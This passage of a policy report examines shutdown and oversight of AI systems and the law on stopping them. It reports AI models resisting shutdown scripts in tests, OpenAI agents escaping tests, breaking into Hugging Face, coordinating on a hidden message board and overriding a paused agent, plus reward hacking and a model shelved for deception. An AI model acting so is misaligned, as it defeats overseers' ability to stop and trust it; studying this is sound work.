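4. Avoid actions that permanently remove options.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi first proves that an agent maximizing a single ordinary reward can't meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a class of situations. In these situations, shutting down earns nothing from then on, some catastrophes earn a positive reward by mistake, and the agent can rewire itself to receive more than twice the highest normal reward forever. An agent that only adds up rewards then has a reason to prefer catastrophe or rewiring to shutdown. The proof depends on all three features, so it doesn't show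 that a single reward would fail in every practical setting.

The five objectives get separate scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task score can range from −10 to +10. Weights of 43 for waiting, 23 for the off switch, 22 for truth, 21 for caution and 1 for the task would satisfy the conditions in the proof if caution is measured on its full scale. Acting without waiting changes the waiting score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 86 points. Truth, caution and the task combined could add at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 20 = 85 points, so the agent waits.

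But the agent waits every time, because the best policy in the one-step version is to ask whenever asking is possible. The office manager would be back to answering a hundred requests a day. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial. The proof that people end up better off assumes a vigilant overseer who always switches the agent off when that is the better choice given what she knows, which doesn't describe people who approve nearly everything without reading it.

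The guarantee also depends on how well developers can turn words such as "truthful" into scores. Nayebi shows that small errors in the learned scores lead to only a small chance of failure, but keeping those errors small in unfamiliar situations is a common problem in machine learning. If an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever break the rules. Developers can feasibly check its behavior only over a limited number of steps.

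Benavoli and colleagues go further and give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for ignoring it. They admit that this is hard to teach a system from examples of what people prefer. Ten years earlier, Soares and colleagues had warned of the opposite danger, that an agent that preserves its ability to shut down above all else might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it still can.

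### What shutdown tests show

In 2025, some leading language models interfered with a shutdown script during tests. Thorstad accepts this as some evidence that current models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that it is much evidence about whether future models would resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe.

The models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them that the shutdown was anything more than an interruption. No serious harm was at stake. The results also came from one study of one kind of task, and much of the resistance came from one of the 13 models. When instructed to allow the shutdown, xAI's Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 0 per cent for its GPT-5. In follow-up work that Thorstad cites, Google DeepMind researchers found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.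 Explaining the reason for the shutdown also eliminated it, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

That last result fits a misunderstanding much better than a drive for self-preservation. But a misunderstanding can still prevent a stop from working, and an office manager in a hurry may give unclear instructions. Benavoli and colleagues highlight a finding that is harder to dismiss. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally takes priority over what the user says.

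A month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident relevant to his reply to Thornley. One agent recognized that it was probably exceeding its instructions and carried on. This shows that a system can represent what people want without acting on it, though it wasn't shutdown resistance, because nobody had asked the agent to stop. Neither the incident nor the 2025 tests establish how the models on sale in December 2026 would respond to a clear order to stop.

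### Training a system to stop

Training can't cover every situation in which someone might want to stop a system. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered what an agent might do in a new one. They assumed that it was equally likely to have learned any goal that fitted its training. Since shutdown rules out all later rewards, they could construct situations where the agent would avoid it under most of these goals. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible for current models, because they learn general ideas. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. He agrees with a more practical suggestion, to include plenty of shutdown requests in training.

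OpenAI's investigation of the July incident found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorized message board. In August the company announced, without giving results, that it was expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

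The size of such a reward matters. If solving a task earns 1 point and stopping earns nothing, then on an impossible task, a cheat that fools the grader one time in 20 earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than stopping earns. If stopping earns 0.5, the model does better to stop. But if stopping earns 0.5 on every task, the model will also give up on possible tasks that it has less than an even chance of solving, much like the agent in the 2015 paper whose shutdown reward was too high. Rewarding only justified stops avoids this, but grading then requires knowing which tasks are impossible. Repeated failure on the 198 unsolved tasks didn't prove that they were impossible.

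A system that stops also has to stay stopped until an authorized person tells it to continue. During the July incident, one agent paused because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. OpenAI is now building exercises to train its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, and to stay within their original task and permissions even when they find exposed passwords or meet persuasive agents.

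The safeguards that can make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer came from the software and system prompt that ChatGPT uses in production, not from training. A model's behaviour can therefore depend heavily on the set-up around it. This is encouraging for customers who use the standard product, but a good record in that set-up is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in another.

In September 2026 Reuters reported, in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model didn't meet the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. The reports don't establish that it would have resisted being shut down. But a model that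 deceives its testers could also appear willing to stop when it isn't, so passing a shutdown test would have been weak evidence that it would let itself be stopped.

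## What does the law require of those who build and use such systems?

Lawmakers put duties on the companies that build AI systems and the people who use them, because a law can't oblige the system itself to stop when told to. Some laws set out what controls a system must have before it is used, while others determine who pays if it causes damage.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies many of its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table lists the overseer's powers and is based on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026. The recruitment agent is an invented example.

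| The overseer must be able to | With a recruitment agent, for example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies | Know that it misreads career breaks, and notice if it rejects everyone from one college |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Remember that a confident ranking may be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 72 is a probability or a rank |
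| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone it ranked last |
| Intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Halt it without leaving half the applicants wrongly rejected |

The overseer must have these powers "as appropriate and proportionate" to the case. Article 14 sets no time limit for halting the system and no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A company could install a working stop button and give it to someone who approves 300 rankings a day without reading them. The duty about over-reliance addresses this problem, but Bainbridge's work suggests that knowing about over-reliance won't be enough to prevent it.

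The power to reverse an output also has practical limits. If the agent has already sent a rejection, the firm can apologize and offer an interview, but the applicant may have taken another job. The power to override matters more for such outputs, but it helps only if the agent waits for a person's answer before acting.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to apply, or both. The deployer must then assign competent people to oversee the system, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains.

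A firm can become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report's examples include creating an agent to sift CVs and putting the firm's own brand on someone else's high-risk system. A small firm that adapts a general-purpose agent for recruitment could therefore take on duties it expected the AI company to fulfil.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

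### Which systems, and from when

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when its use is listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is when the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product.

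A system used for a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) notes that a system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Having a person approve each decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class either, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

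The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, because buying toner isn't on the list of high-risk uses. But the classification depends on the intended purpose stated in the provider's documents, and a general-purpose agent can have many purposes. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft guidelines as making such an agent high-risk unless its documentation consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses. The firm calls this "a very significant expansion" of the requirements.

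None of Article 14 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it less than a week beforehand. The stated reasons were delays in technical standards and national arrangements.

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
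| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The exception for existing systems could leave a lot of software outside the rules. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 need not comply in December unless its design changes significantly. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so how many agents stay exempt may depend on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.

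### A stop for software that only advises

A stop button's function is harder to define for software that recommends how much aid a family should receive than for a robot arm, because the software may do nothing between recommendations.

EU guidance doesn't yet settle what the law requires of those who build and use such systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the requirements to later guidelines. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It gives the example of a public official who checks every amount that a system proposes. Under the guide, a system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, however much autonomy it has. The guide also refers to a continuity plan for restoring the work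 that the system supported, but it doesn't separately define what stopping means for software that only advises.

On that reading, stopping the aid system means that it produces no more recommendations and officials decide applications from the files. A careful office would also mark recommendations that officials had received but not yet acted on, because a fault that justifies a stop may have affected them too. The continuity plan is important because, if the office has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess an application, switching off the software leaves families without money and does not achieve a safe state.

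To address over-reliance, AESIA's guide also suggests that providers include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs during tests and training so that the deployer can find out whether its staff notice. The guide rules this out in live use, because a planted error could become a real one. This restriction makes the test safer but less realistic, since staff who know they are in training may read outputs more carefully than they do in ordinary work.

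### The Machinery Regulation

The delivery robot falls under a different law. From 20 January 2027, a company that sells such a robot in the EU must comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
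- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its safety software. The data must be kept for a year in case a regulator asks for it.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The robot's movement space is the yard, and a monitor with a map can keep the robot inside it. The defined task is harder to enforce, because "Carry parcels between the warehouse and the loading bays" doesn't settle whether the robot may push an empty pallet out of its way. The manufacturer therefore has to describe the task in more detail or restrict what the motors can do.

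Other rules apply to all machines. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Neither the operators nor the machine itself may change its settings or rules if this could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Together, these rules come close to a legal ban on shutdown resistance, and the manufacturer must comply whatever causes the resistance.

The regulation also requires mobile machines that work without constant human control to operate in a protected enclosure, to detect people and obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk assessment. A fence around the yard wouldn't protect the people who work inside it, so the robot would need to detect them. If such a machine needs a remote supervisor, that person may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory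 function is active.

The regulation has a rule against designs that require people to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. Uber's test operator in Tempe had such a job, but the regulation doesn't cover road vehicles.

Machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning must go through a stricter assessment that involves an outside body. This gives manufacturers a reason to use a Simplex design, because if the neural network only plans routes and a fixed program with a map enforces the fence, the learned part performs no safety function. But the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and never changes.

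The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that the move temporarily leaves machinery makers without equivalent AI-specific duties. The objection is fair on data governance and bias, which the Machinery Regulation doesn't cover in the same way. But the rules on self-evolving machines will already apply, and the AI Act's duties for other products don't start until August 2028 either. The gap will be serious if the Commission misses its deadline.

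### Before, during and after a takeover request in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is to blame when control passes from a car to a person, which neither EU law does. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, has general responsibility for ensuring that the car can drive itself safely and legally. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. In most other respects the law treats her as the driver, so she must hold a licence and be sober.

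A takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", starts a transition period during which the car must keep driving safely. The user-in-charge keeps her immunity until she takes control or the period ends. The company must still have designed the car to deal safely with her failure to respond.

Suppose a car on a motorway issues a takeover request at 9:00:00 because of roadworks, and its authorisation allows a transition period of 10 seconds. The table shows who would probably be responsible if the car hit a motorcyclist at different moments.

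| Time of crash | What the person has done | Who answers for the driving | Who pays the motorcyclist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:59:50 | She is reading, as the car allows | The company, to the regulator | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |
| 9:00:05 | She has looked up but not taken control | The company, to the regulator | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |
| 9:00:08 | She took the wheel two seconds earlier | She does, as an ordinary driver | Her insurer, if she was negligent |
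| 9:00:14 | She never responded, and the car is stopping | She can face prosecution, and the company still answers for how the car stopped | Probably the car's insurer, without proof of fault |

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays compensation without proof of fault and can then try to recover the money from the company or anyone else at fault. The motorcyclist therefore doesn't have to find out why a neural network misjudged a lane before being paid.

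If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Company staff can face criminal charges for withholding safety information or giving false information, with heavier penalties if someone is then killed or seriously hurt.

The third row is the hardest to judge. The woman has had control for two seconds, and drivers may need more than half a minute to steady a car after taking over. British law judges careless driving against what a competent and careful driver would do in the circumstances, so a court could make allowances if the car had created the danger. But she would still have to defend herself, while a person who kept her hands off the wheel at 9:00:05 would have immunity. The rule could discourage someone from stepping in early, even when doing so would prevent a crash.

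Cars that don't need a user-in-charge avoid this problem, because a licensed operator takes on duties that a driver would otherwise have. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### Regulators that set the limits themselves

The Act leaves much of the detail of a car's operating limits to its authorisation. Utah regulators have been more direct. The state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Becker's Hospital Review* ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", October 2026).

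The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which excludes isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the fact, and after that checks a weekly sample.

The list limits the damage from a bad conclusion, as a filter on an agent's tools does. As evidence accumulates, the stages move from consent before each action to review afterwards. If doctors found no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the usual statistical bound would put the rate of serious mistakes below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the bound would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the doctors notice every mistake and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

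Sampling catches fewer mistakes. If the system treats 200 patients a week and makes mistakes with two of them, a doctor who checks 20 random cases has about a 19 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. If the mistakes continued at this rate, the checks would probably reveal the problem within a few months, but most of the affected patients would already have used the treatment.

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets broader limits for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Such a weapon must complete an engagement within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

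The choice between stopping and handing over to a person is the same as for a car, but a weapon whose radio link is jammed can't reach an operator and would have to end the engagement. The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. The EU AI Act doesn't fill this gap in Europe because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Who pays for a conclusion nobody foresaw?

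Suppose the delivery robot's network has learned that a gap in the fence is a quick way round a parked lorry. The monitor fails, and the robot leaves the yard and injures a cyclist. Neither the manufacturer nor the firm that runs the yard foresaw this. The cyclist can try to claim in negligence or product liability.

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The defendant usually isn't liable for a kind of harm that a reasonable person couldn't have foreseen. Ryan Calo worried in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that this could leave victims of a robot's unexpected behaviour with nobody to hold responsible.

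But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion that followed burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. A robot leaving its yard and hitting someone is also a foreseeable danger, and is the reason for having a fence monitor. So the cyclist wouldn't need to show that anyone predicted the network's route.

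She would still have to show a lack of care. US courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second position sensor costs £2,000 a year and would prevent a 1 in 200 annual chance of a £1 million injury. The expected loss is £5,000, so leaving out the sensor is careless. If the sensor cost £20,000, leaving it out would pass this test, and the cyclist might get nothing in negligence.

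Under product liability law, someone harmed by a robot has to show that it was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

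Manufacturers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. A manufacturer whose system reached an unforeseen conclusion could argue that no test would have revealed the network's plan. The cyclist could reply that the defect was the failed monitor, which engineers know how to test. The case would be harder if the agent had no such monitor and its limits existed only in its instructions.

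### Contracts made by an agent

The purchasing agent's three £490 orders injure nobody, so the firm's dispute is about contracts. The stationers received valid orders from the firm's account and had no reason to know about a £500 limit, so they can probably insist on payment. Most US states have adopted a 1999 uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did.

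The firm might then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes. If the cap is a year's fees and the agent costs £20 a month, the firm can recover at most £240 of its £1,470. The EU directive wouldn't help, because it covers compensation to people for injury and certain damage, not to businesses for unwanted purchases.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that no person had chosen. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold Ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and argued that the contracts had been a mistake. A majority of the court rejected that argument. It looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, because the program always did what its code told it to do.

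That reasoning fits a simple program that orders twenty boxes of paper when stocks run low. It is much harder to apply to a trained agent acting on one vague instruction, because its developers and user may have had no relevant belief about the order. The case doesn't settle whether a court should look at the instruction, the safeguards, or whether the seller should have realized that something was wrong.

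### Proposals and early decisions

Legal scholars disagree about how far the ordinary rules need to change. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck argued for liability without fault when an autonomous machine causes harm that nobody can explain, because the victim is the person least able to bear the cost. Ryan Abbott proposed a milder rule in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a supplier shows that its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the system's act as they would a person's and hold the supplier liable only if the act was negligent. This would reward companies for replacing human work with safer systems, but it would leave some people harmed by those systems without compensation.

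In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should hold the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards of care, because the systems have no intentions that a court can examine. On this view, a firm can't escape a duty by giving the work to software. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil goes further for the most dangerous systems, proposing strict liability and punitive damages that reflect disasters a company risked but happened to avoid, since a company can't pay compensation after a catastrophe.

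Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in an automated system the nearest person may absorb the blame and protect the company. The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

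Companies have lost in other cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

In August 2025 a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019 involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The driver had been reaching for his phone, and the jury gave him two thirds of the blame. The claimants argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. If other juries accept this argument, a company that describes its product's operating limits in a manual but doesn't enforce them will run a large financial risk.

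Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether their own conduct caused it, so it remains unsettled whether they are liable when a system causes harm by reaching a conclusion they didn't foresee.

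### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to a case that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, deliberately left out safeguards during tests, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

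OpenAI's own account contains evidence on both sides of whether the escape was foreseeable. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so their exact route was hard to foresee. But after the warning signs in May and June, a further escape was much easier to foresee, even if nobody could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the target.

California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It isn't suing for negligence. The unfair competition claim depends partly on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents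 during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

The financial risk depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could instead count misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a pelvic mesh case by counting deceptive communications. The state also seeks restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

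The nuisance claim is less certain. California has used public nuisance law successfully against makers of lead paint, but that paint was still in people's homes when the courts ordered a clean-up. OpenAI, by contrast, says it is isolating its tests better, tightening internet restrictions and adding monitoring. If those changes are convincing, a continuing nuisance may be harder to show. The complaint argues that the danger persists, citing similar attacks discovered since July and OpenAI's alleged refusal to give investigators details of all the incidents.

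The suit also concerns conduct that the EU AI Act largely does not cover. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. OpenAI designed its tests to stay in a closed environment, and the models were experimental. The exclusion leaves unclear whether a test becomes a real-world one when the agents break out.

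No court has ruled on California's claims. The state wants orders that would make OpenAI end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the alleged danger to the public. Those orders could change how the company tests its models without requiring it to switch any of them off.

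## Who may order a powerful AI model shut down, and would the order work?

Some lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento want to go further than California's suit and let officials order a company to shut a model down.

Shutting down a model is a much bigger step than stopping one agent. The core of a language model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. A company that sells access to the model loads copies of this file onto many servers, and each copy serves many customers at once. When the office manager halts her purchasing agent, she ends one job, and the model keeps running for everyone else. If the company withdraws the model, every agent that depends on it stops, including those that were behaving well.

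### The June 2026 shutdown

The US government has already got two powerful AI models withdrawn without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

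An order to shut down a hosted model can therefore work, at least when the company obeys. But this order had a much broader effect than its wording called for, since Americans lost access too. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

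### SB 1047

In 2024, the California Legislature sent the governor the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). Before a developer started training a very large model, the bill would have required it to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the finished model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them, which excluded copies on other people's computers.

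Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided whether to shut a model down, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to report serious incidents but not to be able to shut their models down. Reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (California State Assembly, 2025).

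### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a federal official order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, or a product built on one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The small firm with the purchasing agent would have no duties, but the company whose model the agent uses probably would. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

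A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also mentions throttling, or slowing the model down, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring that, along with milder steps such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so CISA would have to specify in its rules whether it includes deleting copies or stopping the ones that customers run themselves.

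The Secretary could give an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
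- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the item about deaths and damage sets a minimum amount of harm. If the purchasing agent split its £1,470 toner order and kept the total out of a report that a monitor reads, it would arguably have concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. In theory, that could give the Secretary grounds to act against a model that millions of people use. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a full shutdown in this case, but under the bill the Secretary judges that first.

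A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which government inspectors would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

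Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue from a model that earns $500 million a year. But a company whose model earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, and a judge's order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

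The bill exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that this exempts the kind of incident that prompted the bill, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But the sponsors' copy is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the wording probably wasn't written with that incident in mind. The government could also argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", though, so OpenAI could rely on that phrase.

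### California's order and recommendations

In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order told the state to speed up independent oversight of AI companies and to develop proposals for an emergency shutoff, but it didn't itself require any company to install a switch. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the four advisers as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They were asked to consider, among other ideas, placing independent inspectors inside the companies.

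California published the recommendations in November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that officials would be able to order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut their models down in an emergency, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

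A demonstration could be the most useful of these. A company might believe it can stop a model, then find out during an emergency that one copy is still running. In July, OpenAI discovered a leftover version of a model several days after it had begun shutting the others down. A drill could involve withdrawing a model from one group of test customers, timing how long the last request takes to end, and searching the company's servers for unlisted copies.

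The shorter deadline would help less if a company is slow to notice the problem. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. A 48-hour deadline starting that day would have expired on 22 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. Either report would have come too late to stop the break-in, though an earlier one could warn other companies.

| | SB 1047 | Federal bill | California recommendations |
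|---|---|---|---|
| Who could decide on a shutdown | The developer | The developer or DHS | The developer, or the state if the developer refuses to act |
| What the developer must be able to do | Promptly stop training and any copies it controls | Stop the model, cut off users or accounts, and shut it down | Demonstrate an emergency shutdown |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
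| Position in early December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In committee | No bill yet |

### Where the proposals stand

Neither the federal government nor California has a kill switch law yet. Rep. Ted Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

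The Senate has its own kill switch bill, S. 5417, and Representative Thomas Kean has announced another in the House. Senators have also worked on a broader AI bill. In September Semafor reported a growing view that only a draft from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it covered catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which is much narrower than a general power to shut models down.

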